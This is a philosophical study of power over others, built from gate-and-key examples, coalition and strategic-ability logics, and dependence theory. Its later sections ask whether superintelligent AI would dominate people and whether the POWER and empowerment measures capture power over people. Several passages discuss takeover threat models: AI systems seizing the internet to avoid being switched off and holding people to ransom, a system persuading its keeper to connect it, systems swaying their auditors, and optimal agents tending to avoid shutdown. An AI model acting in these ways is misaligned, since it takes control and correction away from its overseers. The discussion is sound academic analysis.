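Dahl, Menge and Forst all define power over others by what the other person does, thinks or is disposed to do. On such definitions, Ada's ability to keep Ben's letters does not by itself give her power over him. A reductive view that included only the ability to bring about other people's conduct would be too narrow because it would leave this ability out. The argument for the inclusion claim avoids the problem because it covers what A can get B to do *or undergo*. A definition in terms of payoffs alone would also be too narrow, since it would leave out Ada's ability to move Ben into the hall with the lamp.

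It would be strange to say that parents gain power over their child only once it is old enough to respond to rewards or threats. They can feed a newborn or let it starve, though it is too young to learn any rule they might set. This counts against defending the conduct definitions by saying that Ada's control of the letters is power over Ben only because she could attach a condition to it. That explanation works for Ben, who can learn what she wants and act on it, but not for a newborn.

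## Power over others' choices in the logic of strategic ability

When Ada locks the gate, Ben stays in the yard and also loses the ability to leave. The second result is a fact about someone else's ability, and a list of what Ada can achieve could easily omit it. Since the late 1990s, logicians and computer scientists have developed formal languages that can treat such a fact as an outcome. These languages let us check how much of power over people we can express as an ability to bring about outcomes.

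### What a group can guarantee

Marc Pauly's *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* (2002) presents Coalition Logic, whose basic formula means that a group C can act together to guarantee that some statement φ becomes true. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, published the same year by Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, presents ATL, a language for describing computer systems that have to work whatever their surroundings do. In ATL, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ means that C can guarantee φ whatever everyone else does. Xφ means that φ is true at the next step, Gφ that it is true from now on, and Fφ that it is true at some point. *Model Theory and Proof Theory of Coalgebraic Predicate Logic* (2017) notes that Coalition Logic is essentially the next-step part of ATL.

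To define ⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ, Alur and colleagues imagine a contest between two sides. At each step the first side chooses a move for every member of C, and then the second side chooses moves for everybody else. The formula is true if the first side has a strategy that makes φ true however the second side plays. For a single step, this means:

⟨⟨C⟩⟩Xφ is true if the members of C have moves such that, whatever moves the others make, φ is true in the resulting state.

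Whether a player can secure a result can depend on whether they know the others' choices before making their own. Suppose Ada puts a lamp in either the yard or the hall, and Ben wants to sit by it. If he has to choose his seat at the same moment as she places the lamp, neither seat guarantees that he will be near it. If he sees the lamp first, he can always go to it. Pauly's *Logic for Social Software* (2001) calls a player α-effective for a result if one choice secures it against everything the others might do, and β-effective if the player has a reply that secures it for each thing they might do. The formula with double brackets requires α-effectiveness.

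This is a strict test. Dahl's teacher fails it because he made it very likely that Jones would read the book but could not guarantee it. Under this test, Weber's phrase "despite resistance" becomes "despite anything the others are able to do", which includes things that nobody would want to do.

The central principle of Coalition Logic is *superadditivity*. If groups B and C have no members in common, then

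⟨⟨B⟩⟩Xφ and ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Xψ together imply ⟨⟨B and C⟩⟩X(φ and ψ).

If Ada can guarantee that the gate is locked and Ben can guarantee that he is singing, together they can guarantee that he sings behind a locked gate. So two separate groups can never guarantee contradictory results, because they could then bring about a contradiction by acting together. The principle is consistent with a group being able to do more than its members' separate abilities add up to, as with the three assassins.

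The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) illustrates the powers of groups with the treaty that founded the European Economic Community. From 1958 to 1973, a proposal from the Commission needed 12 votes in the Council. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. No country could pass or block a proposal by itself, but the three largest could together pass one. Luxembourg could never turn a losing group into a winning one on these proposals, because the other countries' votes were all even and so never added up to 11.

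The entry also points out that we can describe outcomes in more or less detail. If the outcome includes how each country voted, Luxembourg can guarantee that it votes yes. Both descriptions are correct, but we need the less detailed one to know how much Luxembourg's vote mattered.

### The gate as a game

Suppose Ben is in a yard with a gate. Ada moves first and either locks the gate or leaves it open. Ben then either sets off for the gate or stays where he is. He gets out if he sets off and the gate is open, and otherwise he remains in the yard. Nothing changes after that. In a second version of the game, Ada has a third possible first move, which is to carry Ben out. The table shows which formulas are true before Ada moves.

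| Formula | Meaning | Lock only | Lock or carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨Ada⟩⟩G not-out | Ada can guarantee that Ben never gets out | True | True |
| ⟨⟨Ada⟩⟩F out | Ada can guarantee that Ben gets out | False | True |
| ⟨⟨Ben⟩⟩G not-out | Ben can guarantee that he never gets out | True | False |
| ⟨⟨Ben⟩⟩F out | Ben can guarantee that he gets out | False | False |
| ⟨⟨Ada, Ben⟩⟩F out | Ada and Ben together can guarantee that he gets out | True | True |
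| ⟨⟨Ada⟩⟩X not-⟨⟨Ben⟩⟩X out | Ada can make Ben unable to get out | True | True |
| ⟨⟨Ada⟩⟩X ⟨⟨Ben⟩⟩X out | Ada can make Ben able to get out | True | True |

In the first version, the first four rows are the same for Ada and Ben. Each can guarantee that Ben stays in, Ada by locking the gate and Ben by sitting still, and neither can guarantee that he gets out. If we compared only what each can guarantee about where Ben ends up, we would therefore find no difference between Ada, who has the key, and Ben, who is behind the gate. Alur and colleagues describe a similar game in which a train asks to enter a railway crossing and a controller grants, denies or delays the request. The controller can keep the train out for good but can't make it go in.

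The difference appears only when Ben's ability takes the place of the outcome, as in the last two rows. We need both rows because one alone does not establish control. Only Ben can move after the first step, so Ada cannot get him out then, whatever has happened. ⟨⟨Ben⟩⟩X not-⟨⟨Ada⟩⟩X out is therefore also true, although Ben has taken nothing away from her. Ada controls whether Ben is able to leave because she can make him either able or unable to. Ben has no such control over any of her abilities.

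So we can express this power over Ben using only ability operators, provided that other people's abilities count as outcomes. That supports the inclusion claim. It also helps answer the complaint that the reductive view is circular, because "Ben is unable to get out" describes a state of affairs without mentioning Ada or who has power over whom.

The result is less helpful for the demarcation claim. Suppose the gate has rusted shut and Cora has the only ladder. She can lend it to Ben or keep it at home, so she too can make him able or unable to get out, and the same formulas are true of her as of Ada. People would disagree about whether Cora has power over Ben or can merely help him. The logic doesn't settle this, because it treats keeping the ladder at home as a move like any other. Someone who thinks the lock and the ladder differ must add something to the model, such as what would have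 happened if Ada or Cora had not been there.

Carrying is simpler, because the outcome is just a fact about where Ben is. If Ada can carry him out, then ⟨⟨Ada⟩⟩F out becomes true and, by superadditivity, Ben can no longer guarantee that he stays in. Foucault and Forst refuse to call this power, but the formulas express it clearly whether or not we agree with them.

The same method works for Lane's printers. With the tribunal, a printer whom she dismisses for his opinions can guarantee his own reinstatement, but if Lane's father replaces the tribunal, the printer can guarantee it only together with him. This captures much of what Pettit means by a check on power, but only if we treat the tribunal as part of the rules of the game and the father as a player in it. If the tribunal could ignore the law, we would have to make it a player too, and the two cases would look the same. So we have to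 decide how reliable an institution is before we can build the model.

### Why nobody controls a choice at the moment of choosing

Philosophers of action have developed a related family of logics around the phrase "sees to it that", usually shortened to *stit*. In these logics, an agent sees to it that φ if φ is true in every possibility that her choice leaves open. "Ada can see to it that φ" means that one of her available choices guarantees φ.

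Stit logics assume the *independence of agents*. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (2024) explains that no agent can stop another from making an available choice at the moment of choice, so any combination of the agents' choices is possible. Suppose Ada locks the gate at the moment Ben decides whether to go. If his options are "get out" and "stay", the assumption fails, because her locking the gate and his getting out can't both happen. We have to describe his first option as setting off for the gate. Ada can then see to it that he doesn't get out, but not that he doesn't set off.

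This excludes only power over a choice that the other person is making at the same time. Ada can act earlier and so leave Ben with fewer options when he chooses. She can also leave his options as they are and change what he would gain or lose by each. Or Ben can let her decide for him, for example by signing a power of attorney.

Alur and colleagues show how much timing matters with an example in which a program sets the value of a variable x and its environment sets the value of y. In one version, the environment chooses y without regard to what the program is doing. In the other, the environment can see the new value of x before it sets y. Alur and colleagues represent this by letting the environment choose among four rules: make y true, make y false, make y the same as x, or make y the opposite of x. Both versions allow the same sequences of events, but only in the second can the environment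 guarantee that x and y are always equal.

If x stands for Ben's reading and y for Ada's handing over his letters, this is what Thibaut and Kelley called the conversion of fate control into behavior control. Independence still holds, because Ada can adopt any rule and Ben can read or sing under it. We could not determine whether she had this power from a complete record of how their days could go, since the possible days are the same with it and without it.

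*A minimal coalition logic* (2024) drops the assumption of independence, along with the assumptions that every group always has something it can do and that everyone's actions together fix a single result. This suits cases where two people's actions exclude each other. For example, Ada and Ben may each be able to take the last seat on a bus, though they can't both take it. Superadditivity need not hold in such cases. But the exclusion is mutual, so dropping independence doesn't show that either has power over the other's choice.

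### Giving the key away

ATL does not explain where people's abilities come from. In 2005 Wiebe van der Hoek and Michael Wooldridge proposed a logic in which abilities come from controlling true-or-false variables, each belonging to exactly one agent. Suppose Ada controls "the gate is open" and Ben controls "Ben walks". Ben gets out if both are true.

Their basic operator covers what a group could bring about by changing its own variables if nothing else changed. If the gate happens to be open, Ben can get out in this sense. But he cannot guarantee that he will get out, as ATL requires, because Ada might lock the gate as he sets off. Harriet Taylor was in the same position after she married Mill, who had legal powers over her but did not use them.

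Van der Hoek, Walther and Wooldridge (2010), in *Reasoning About the Transfer of Control*, added steps in which one agent gives a variable to another. Ada can give away only a variable she controls, and handing over the key leaves the gate as it was. Ben then controls both variables and can guarantee that he gets out. One of their formulas describes an agent who gives away variables one at a time until the recipient can bring about φ. They distinguish *first-order control*, over the state of the world, from *second-order control*, over what other agents can control.

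Second-order control in this logic is narrower than power over people, because an individual can change how control is divided only by giving some of her own away. Ada can give Ben the key, but she can't take it back unless he returns it, and no one can steal it. Using her second-order control in this way therefore leaves her with less power. To reduce what Ben can do, she has to use her first-order control and lock the gate. The logic gives a good account of delegation but would need further rules to cover confiscation.

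Some powers change other people's duties. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld used "power" for the ability to alter legal relations, as an owner does by selling a house or a judge by issuing an order. Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, present a stit logic with operators for time and duty that can formalise this idea. A logic of this kind could distinguish a case where Ada is a warden from one where she found the key in the street. She can lock the gate in both cases, but she can order Ben to stay, and so put him under a duty to obey, only if she is a warden. If duties count as outcomes, this power is also an ability to bring about an outcome. But the model must already include the law that gives wardens their authority.

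### Threats, goals and dependence

Threats are harder to represent in ATL. Suppose the gate has no lock and Ada threatens to burn Ben's letters if he leaves. Ben can still leave, so Ada can't guarantee that he stays in. The threat also doesn't add to her abilities, since she could have burned the letters before she made it. ATL represents her ability to destroy the letters, but not her ability to use this to keep him at home.

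To explain why Ben stays in, we need to know what he wants. Pauly remarks that his strategic games are strictly speaking only *game forms*, which lack the players' preferences. Kurzen's (2009) *Reasoning about cooperation, actions and preferences* develops a logic of group power that represents preferences explicitly. If Ben values the letters much more than a walk and takes the threat seriously, he will stay in. Ada's ability to keep him in is then conditional, because it holds against any choice he might sensibly make but not against every choice open to him.

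Lorini, Troquard and colleagues, in *Grounding Power on Actions and Mental Attitudes*, add both beliefs and goals, and require people to know what they are doing. Suppose that a treasure lies behind one of two doors and you don't know which. You know that opening one of them would get you the treasure, but you have no power to get it in their sense, because there is no door that you correctly believe has the treasure behind it. By this standard, the students who unknowingly gave each other points and shocks in the button experiment had no power over each other.

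They then define several kinds of power over another person. Agent i has *influencing power* over j if i can ensure that j intends to do a certain act. She has *indirect power* over j if she can ensure that j brings about a certain result. In both definitions, the outcome that i ensures is what j intends or does. Agent i has *dependence-based power* over j if j wants something that the other agents, including j, cannot bring about without i.

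The third kind draws on the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi, who derives social power from people's goals and their dependence on one another. If Ben has a goal he can achieve only with Ada's help, he depends on her, and this gives her power over him. Once she knows this, she can influence what he does through offers or threats. Castelfranchi (2015), in *Some Issues on Power Cognitive Foundation, Complex Dynamics, Social Functions*, also examines how people transfer and accumulate power, and argues that this process necessarily tends towards inequality if left to itself.

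Lorini and colleagues prove a theorem that follows the same steps. In their example, one country is considering an embargo against another, which could respond with a military attack. The first country wants to avoid war, which depends on whether the second attacks. If the second can persuade the first that an embargo would lead to an attack, the second has the power to prevent the embargo. The theorem does not require that the second country would really attack, so it covers a successful bluff.

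Dependence also separates threats from warnings, since Ben depends on Ada for the safety of his letters but not for whether the wall falls. But it doesn't separate threats from offers. If a dealer needs to sell a car and only one buyer has the money, the buyer has dependence-based power over the dealer. With a second buyer who could pay as much, the dealer no longer depends on the first. This agrees with Thibaut and Kelley's view of alternatives.

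The definition is still broad. It implies that Ada depends on Ben, and that he has power over her, because he could snatch the book she wants to read by the gate. Sichman and Demazeau, who used dependence theory to design software agents that reason about one another, explicitly accept this result. They hold that an agent depends on anyone who can help it achieve a goal or prevent it from doing so.

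In ATL, Ada and Ben can together get Ben out of the yard, even if Ada has no reason to cooperate. In *Dependence in games and dependence games*, groups can force outcomes only where their members depend on one another. By that standard, Ada and Ben would have this ability as a group only if Ada also needed something from Ben.

Because dependence requires a goal, this approach fails when Ada locks the gate and Ben never wants to go out. He doesn't depend on her for leaving, so she has no dependence-based power over him here. If she had talked him out of wanting to leave, she would have ended that power, which is nearly the opposite of Lukes's view that shaping people's desires is a way of exercising power over them. The ATL formulas give a more plausible answer, since they don't mention what Ben wants, and Ada can still make him unable to leave.

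## Whether greater capability alone gives AI systems power over people

Ada can make Ben unable to leave the yard because she has the key, even if she is no cleverer or stronger than he is. Some writers on artificial intelligence think that a wide enough gap in ability could also give one party power over another. They argue that an AI system far more capable than any human being would have power over everyone, however well it behaved.

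### Gorillas and pets

In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing said that we should expect machines to take control. In the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell reconstructs Turing's reasoning. Our power over the world comes from our intelligence, so machines more intelligent than we are will also be more powerful, and we can't expect to keep power over them forever. Russell compares our prospects with those of gorillas. According to Information Matters, mountain gorillas almost died out in the 1980s, and conservation has since raised their number to about 1,000. Their survival still depends on what people decide. Conitzer makes a similar comparison with ants. He imagines humans whose aims match those of ants in various ways, and finds no version that would satisfy the ants completely.

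The fullest statement of the argument comes from Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*. He starts from a remark by Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, that if we are lucky, computers might keep us as pets. Sparrow answers that the pets of kind owners are still pets. He relies on Pettit's idea that an unchecked power to interfere is domination even if nobody uses it. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, a reply to Sparrow, sets the argument out in numbered premises. The part that concerns power comes to this:

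1. A friendly superintelligence could interfere in our choices.
2. We would have no reliable way to control whether or how it did so.
3. Anyone with an uncontrolled power to interfere in other people's choices dominates them.
4. So a friendly superintelligence would dominate us, even if it never interfered.

Sparrow considers the reply that a friendly system would ask us what we wanted and act on the answer. He points out that good governments do this too, but their citizens can overthrow them as a last resort. We could not overthrow a system that outwitted every attempt to limit it.

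Luck objects that the same reasoning would give us grounds to wish that God did not exist, since God would have at least as much power as the machine and we would have no more control over him. Luck addresses this to people who would like there to be a God, and it gives them a good reason to doubt that such domination must be bad. But it gives them no reason to doubt that such domination would be power over people, since hardly anyone who hopes that God exists denies that he would have that power.

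### More powerful than, and power over

Russell often puts his worry as a question, as in an interview for NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*: "How do you retain power forever over entities more powerful than human beings?" "Power over" and "more powerful than" have different meanings. One wrestler can be more powerful than another on a different continent, even if they never affect each other.

The history of gorillas shows the difference between intelligence and power over others. In 1500, the people of Iceland were as intelligent as we are, but they had no power over gorillas, which they had never heard of. People who lived near the forests had some power over gorillas because they could hunt them. Later generations had much more because they had guns, roads and a use for the land. Their intelligence helps explain how they got these things, but earlier people were just as intelligent.

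A defender of the argument can say that a very intelligent system would soon get the means it lacked. This may well be true, but it is a prediction that capability will lead to power, and it needs its own evidence. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats it as one of several steps. Someone who fears superhuman AI agents because they might take power has to hold that they would seek it, get it, and leave humanity without power as a result.

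In another respect, the comparison with gorillas understates the danger. People have a great deal of fate control over gorillas because they can protect them or fell their forest. But they can't tell a gorilla that they will fell the forest unless it obeys, whereas an AI system could make that kind of threat to us.

### Whose power it would be

Suppose Ada puts an AI system in charge of the gate, and one morning Ben finds the gate locked. It is not obvious who has power over him. Abizadeh holds that only intentional agents have social power, which he distinguishes from the causal powers that any object has. A flood could keep Ben indoors, but it is not an intentional agent, so it does not have the kind of power over him that Ada has.

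Some AI systems may be agents in this sense. Tarsney describes an artificial agent, very roughly, as a system that has goals and beliefs about the world and does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals. He thinks that language models are not especially agentic on their own, but that people can build them into larger systems that plan and act on a user's instructions.

Abizadeh's welcome test is whether an outcome would come about if a given agent favoured it, and it helps to identify who or what has power over Ben. If the gate would open as soon as Ada wanted it open, she has the power and the system is only a tool. If the gate follows some goal of the system's own, whatever Ada now wants, the system has power over Ben and she has lost hers. If a fault has jammed the gate and it would stay shut whatever anyone wanted, nobody has power over Ben. Ada and the system can also both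 have power, for example if it decides when the gate opens each day but she can switch it off.

For most AI systems in use, the people who run them are more likely than the systems themselves to have power over others. *Digital Domination* (2025), a republican article on AI, argues that the algorithms behind online advertising and social media already threaten people's freedom because they influence users who have little power over them. But it attributes the resulting political power to company executives and others behind the algorithms. Sparrow's argument, by contrast, concerns a system that nobody can direct any longer. A superintelligence that obeyed its owner perfectly would not itself dominate us, though its owner might.

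### The hermit's rifle

A hermit lives on a mountain with a rifle better than any weapon in the valley below. He has never come down, and the villagers have forgotten him. He could kill any of them, and none could match him in a fight. Despite this gap in ability, it sounds wrong to say that they live under his power.

Republicans can explain why. *Does a Mugger Dominate?* (Gädeke 2020) reports that Pettit requires a capacity that is more or less ready for use. A villain who has left his gun at home has only a potential capacity to interfere with the people in the park, and the same is true of the hermit with his rifle at home and the baker. Someone who treats power simply as ability would say that the hermit has some power over the baker, because he can shoot him, but that this power is slow and uncertain. The hermit needs a day to walk down, and the baker can use that day if anyone sees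 him coming.

An AI system that nobody consults, on a computer with no network connection, is like the hermit in having no contact with other people. Defenders of the capability argument usually reply that a clever enough system would gain contact, perhaps by persuading its keeper to connect it. If so, gaining contact is one more outcome it can bring about, and its isolation protects nobody. But this depends on the keeper and on whether there is a cable to connect, as well as on how clever the system is, just as the hermit's ability to reach other people depends on there being a path down the mountain.

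The weaker side often creates contact by making itself dependent. In a talk covered by Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*, Russell imagined AI systems taking over the internet so that nobody could switch them off. People could still shut the internet down, but he estimated that they would lose tens of trillions of dollars and perhaps thousands or millions of lives. The systems would be "holding us to ransom". This has the same form as Ada's threat to burn Ben's letters. The systems' hold on us would come from what we stood to lose, and removing a less capable system from the same supply chains would do just as much damage.

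The second way is slower. Office workers, governments and universities hand over one task after another, and lose their own skills until they can't take the work back. The gap in ability is then partly a result of their dependence. A system that was no better than its users when they began to rely on it could end up with a lot of power over them, just as a landlord can have power over a more capable tenant who has nowhere else to go.

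### The people who uphold the relation

Gädeke's account of domination is the most direct challenge to the capability argument. She points out that a slave may be stronger and cleverer than his master, but the master still dominates him because the law makes the slave his property and other people enforce the law. She calls the master's capacity to interfere *robust* because it persists when circumstances change. A mugger in a well-ordered society has only an *opportunistic* capacity, which disappears as soon as someone turns up who would stop him. She counts only the robust kind as domination.

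On this view, domination depends on third parties, whom Wartenberg calls peripheral agents and Nicholas Vrousalis, as Abizadeh notes, calls *regulators*. The idea fits many AI systems well. Suppose a bank uses a program to score loan applications. If every lender in the country relies on the score, a low one can keep a family from buying a house, even if the program is no more capable than the clerk it replaced. If lenders ignored the scores, a far more capable program would have no effect on the family.

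Gädeke's view fits the capability argument less well, because she explicitly sets aside the case Sparrow relies on, that of a being, such as a deity or an alien, whose power might be so overwhelming that it needed no one's support and no human could control it. She does so because she understands domination as a denial of status, and status as a practice among human beings. Her view could be extended in two ways. If domination depends on robustness, an overwhelmingly powerful AI system would dominate us even without peripheral agents, since its capacity would survive whatever anyone did. If domination depends on social status, the system would be a terrible threat, as the mugger is, but would not dominate anyone.

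Gädeke also says that the absence of effective institutions itself empowers the forceful, and she counts this as domination with a social origin. She could therefore say that a powerful AI system dominates people if governments could have restrained it but did not. Both the system's capability and others' failure to restrain it would then matter.

### Fourteen minutes of persuasion

There is good evidence that capability can give AI systems influence over what people think and do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with either an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Participants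 were not told whether their partner was an AI system or a human, and a control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

The strongest human opponents were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics and had paid time to research them. They moved people 8.3 points further than the control conversation did, and the AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters then trained against the AI that had beaten them, which narrowed its lead to 4.1 points. In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence over the control group, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

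This is power by Dahl's measure, because the conversation changed what people later did. Forst would agree if the persuader intended that result. Pettit would count only the deceptive or manipulative part as interference. That part may not be small, since participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both were about equally persuasive.

None of this amounts to a standing relation between an AI system and the people it talked to, who could end the conversation after two exchanges and lose nothing. The researchers also chose which side the AI argued for, so by the welcome test the changes in opinion followed the researchers' wishes. Hackenburg and colleagues think the benefits of such systems could go to whoever can deploy the best ones, or to the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for. If either happens, the people who deploy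 or control the systems will have the lasting power, rather than the systems.

The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared for both. The experiments did not test whether the effects add up for someone who talks to the same assistant every day.

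Such a person may come to rely on the assistant's judgment. Hackenburg and colleagues cite *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) as evidence that AI can change people's moral views. Deferring to advice does not by itself put anyone under the adviser's power, since a patient who always follows her doctor's advice can stop. The doctor would have power over her if she could no longer judge for herself or find another doctor, and Russell predicts this for people who hand their thinking to machines.

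### Checking someone who is more able

Sparrow's second premise is that nothing we did could control a superintelligence. But a check doesn't always have to match the ability of the party it restrains. Freestone's *The perennial alignment problem* retells the anthropologist Richard Wrangham's account of early human groups, in which coalitions of weaker men killed tyrannical leaders in their sleep. Each leader could have beaten any one of his killers in a fair fight. Similarly, Lane may be much cleverer than the members of the tribunal that reinstates her printers. They need only understand what she did and have people who will carry out their decision.

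Both checks depend on conditions that might not hold for a superintelligence. Rost (2026) argues in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* that theories of governance have always assumed that rulers and ruled have comparable minds. The conspirators needed a tyrant who slept and did not overhear them. The tribunal must be able to follow the case, and Lane must not be able to win over its members and officers. If she could talk anyone into anything, a second tribunal and a free press would give her printers little more protection, because she could win over the tribunal and the press too. Hackenburg and colleagues mention a related danger, that AI systems with bad objectives could sway the people who audit them. Pettit's informal checks, such as the prospect of being shunned, work only on someone who cares about them.

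In the persuasion experiments, one check on the AI succeeded. When the researchers limited it to messages of about 50 words, sent after about a minute and a half, its advantage over the trained debaters vanished. Hours of coaching had not closed that gap. Without the limit, the AI wrote almost 300 words at once and made about three times as many factual claims. The researchers could impose the limit because they ran the platform and the AI had no way around it.

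It is therefore easier to limit a system before it becomes more capable than people. Russell wants governments to regulate AI as they regulate aeroplanes, with safety requirements that developers must meet before release. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he called this "a barrier across the track". He does not regard subordination as inevitable, because he also argues, in an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, that machines uncertain about their true objective would be more deferential and easier to control.

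It is less clear whether a deferential character is a check at all. Sparrow says that we would be free only if the system *could not* act against our interests, presumably because its design prevented it from ever wanting to. He doubts that anything so limited would be an agent. Luck replies that his readers are, he hopes, incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, yet they are agents. Sparrow also faces a further difficulty. He bases his charge of domination on the fact that the system would succeed in harming us if it wanted to, and this may be true even of a system that can never want to. If he keeps to that test, no limit on a system's desires would set us free, and only limits on what it can do would help.

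### Which gap in ability is enough

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "capable", which can refer to what Morriss called ability or to what he called ableness. The hermit and the disconnected computer are very capable in the first sense, but we can infer nothing from this about their power over anyone. The second sense takes account of actual conditions. On Gilabert's definition, a system that can, in this sense, settle what happens to us has power over us, provided only that it is an agent. Sparrow uses "could interfere" in this second sense in his first premise, so he assumes contact as well as intelligence.

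Only Hobbes's 1640 definition counts greater capability alone as power, but the faster runner in the race for the apple has power in that sense without having power over anyone. Pettit also requires that the stronger party know what it can do and face no effective check. Gädeke adds that its position must have social support, at least in every case she considers. According to Pettit, Kolodny's account of subordination applies only between natural persons, so it excludes AI systems. On that account, a machine could ruin us without being our superior, and the people to worry about would be its owners.

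## Whether measures of an AI system's power count its power over people

A system's intelligence alone does not show how much power it has, because even a brilliant program can bring about very little on a disconnected computer. Some researchers have therefore tried to measure what a system could achieve from the situation it is in. Two influential measures start from power-to, the power to bring about outcomes, and neither formula mentions people. But according to *Automatic Authorities* (2024), most scholars who stress the importance of AI and power have power over people in mind. Whether the two measures still count that power is a practical version of the question of whether power-over is a kind of power-to.

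### POWER, an average over possible goals

Some researchers had argued that highly intelligent agents would tend to seek power whatever their goals, while others thought that this attributed human instincts to machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) wanted to settle part of this dispute by proof, which required a definition of power. They adopted the view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals, a view close to Morriss's, and called their measure POWER.

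In their model, the world is always in one of a finite number of states. At each step the agent chooses an action, and the current state and the action together determine how likely each next state is. A goal is a *reward function*, which gives every state a number. The definition is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)].

- s is the agent's current state, and R(s) is the reward for being in it.
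- γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. A reward counts γ times as much for each step the agent has to wait for it.
- V*(s) is the largest total reward, discounted in this way, that the agent could get from s onwards by acting in the best way for the goal R.
- E is the average over a probability distribution of reward functions.

Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent has no control over the state it is already in. The fraction at the front converts the discounted total reward into a reward per step. An agent that receives a reward of x at every step after the present one has a discounted total of γx/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the fraction gives x again.

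Suppose the reward of each state is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. An agent that can never leave its state has a POWER of 1/2, the average reward of a state. If it can move to either of two states and stay there, its POWER is 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers. With n states to choose from, its POWER is n/(n + 1). Turner and colleagues proved more generally that an agent with more options tends to have more POWER, and that for most reward functions it is best to keep options open. In many environments, keeping options open includes avoiding shutdown, since a system that is switched off has only one state left.

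### Empowerment, the information in an agent's actions

The other measure, *empowerment*, is older and makes no use of goals. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, defines it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors register later. Engineers use channel capacity for the most information that a line can carry from sender to receiver. Here the agent's actions are the message, and the later state of the world is what arrives. For an agent in state s,

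empowerment(s) = max I(A; S′).

A is the agent's action, or sequence of actions, and S′ is the later state. I(A; S′) is the *mutual information* between them, or how much an observer learns about A by seeing S′. The maximum is over all the probabilities with which the agent might choose its actions. The unit is the bit, which is the information given by the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

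If Ada can turn a lamp on or off, anyone who later looks at the lamp can tell which she did, so her empowerment is 1 bit. If a fault makes the lamp come on at random whatever she does, her empowerment is 0. When nothing happens by chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach, so four reachable states give 2 bits.

Turner and colleagues criticise empowerment because someone has to choose how many steps ahead to look, and in one of their examples the score depends on whether that number is odd or even. They also object that the score can ignore how much control an agent has over the states along the way. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) avoids the second problem by measuring information about the whole sequence of states and letting the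 agent react as events unfold, but it still fixes the number of steps in advance.

### The inheritance argument

There is a simple reason to expect both measures to include power over people:

1. If an AI system has power over a person, it can bring about some outcome that consists in what that person does or undergoes.
2. The measure counts the system's ability to bring about outcomes of every kind.
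3. So the measure counts the system's power over that person.

We can call this the inheritance argument, since the measure is supposed to inherit power-over from power-to. The first step applies the argument for the inclusion claim to a machine. The second step depends on the model, because "every kind" can only cover outcomes the model describes.

### A lamp and a person

Suppose Ada can switch a lamp on or off once, and Ben either stays in the room or leaves. The result is then permanent, so the discount factor γ cancels out. Each of the four possible outcomes has an independent reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and Ada's POWER is the average reward of the best outcome she can secure.

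If Ben tosses a coin to decide whether to stay, Ada controls only the lamp, and he is equally likely to stay or leave whether she switches it on or off. The better of these two options is worth 37/60 (about 0.62) to her on average. If she can also decide what Ben does, she can pick the best of all four outcomes, which is worth 4/5 on average. Her POWER rises by 11/60 because she has gained power over Ben, as the inheritance argument implies.

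If a second lamp replaces Ben, Ada's POWER is 37/60 when the lamp comes on at random and 4/5 when she controls it. Her empowerment rises from 1 bit to 2 bits whether she gains control of Ben or of the second lamp. Neither calculation uses the fact that Ben is a person.

The table adds two further cases and shows what happens to POWER when the goals concern only the lamp or only Ben.

| What Ben does | POWER, goals about both | POWER, goals about the lamp | POWER, goals about Ben | Empowerment |
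|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays or leaves at random | 37/60 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Always leaves | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Stays if the lamp is on, leaves if it is off | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 bit |
| Whatever Ada decides | 4/5 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2 bits |

If the goals concern only the lamp, Ada scores 2/3 in every row, even when she has complete control over whether Ben stays. A model of an AI system that left people out of its goals would also fail to measure the system's power over them.

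A measure that includes people may still not give a higher score for power over them. In the third row, Ada can use the lamp to get Ben to stay or leave, which Thibaut and Kelley called behavior control. In the second row, she has no influence over him. But in each row, her POWER over goals about both the lamp and Ben is 2/3 and her empowerment is 1 bit, because she can reach exactly two outcomes. Only the column for goals about Ben shows the difference.

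A defender could reply that we should use this column to measure power over people. Empowerment allows a similar choice. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), a *sensor* selects the parts of the future state that an agent seeks to control. If the sensor covered only Ben, Ada's empowerment would be 0 bits in the first two rows and 1 bit in the last two.

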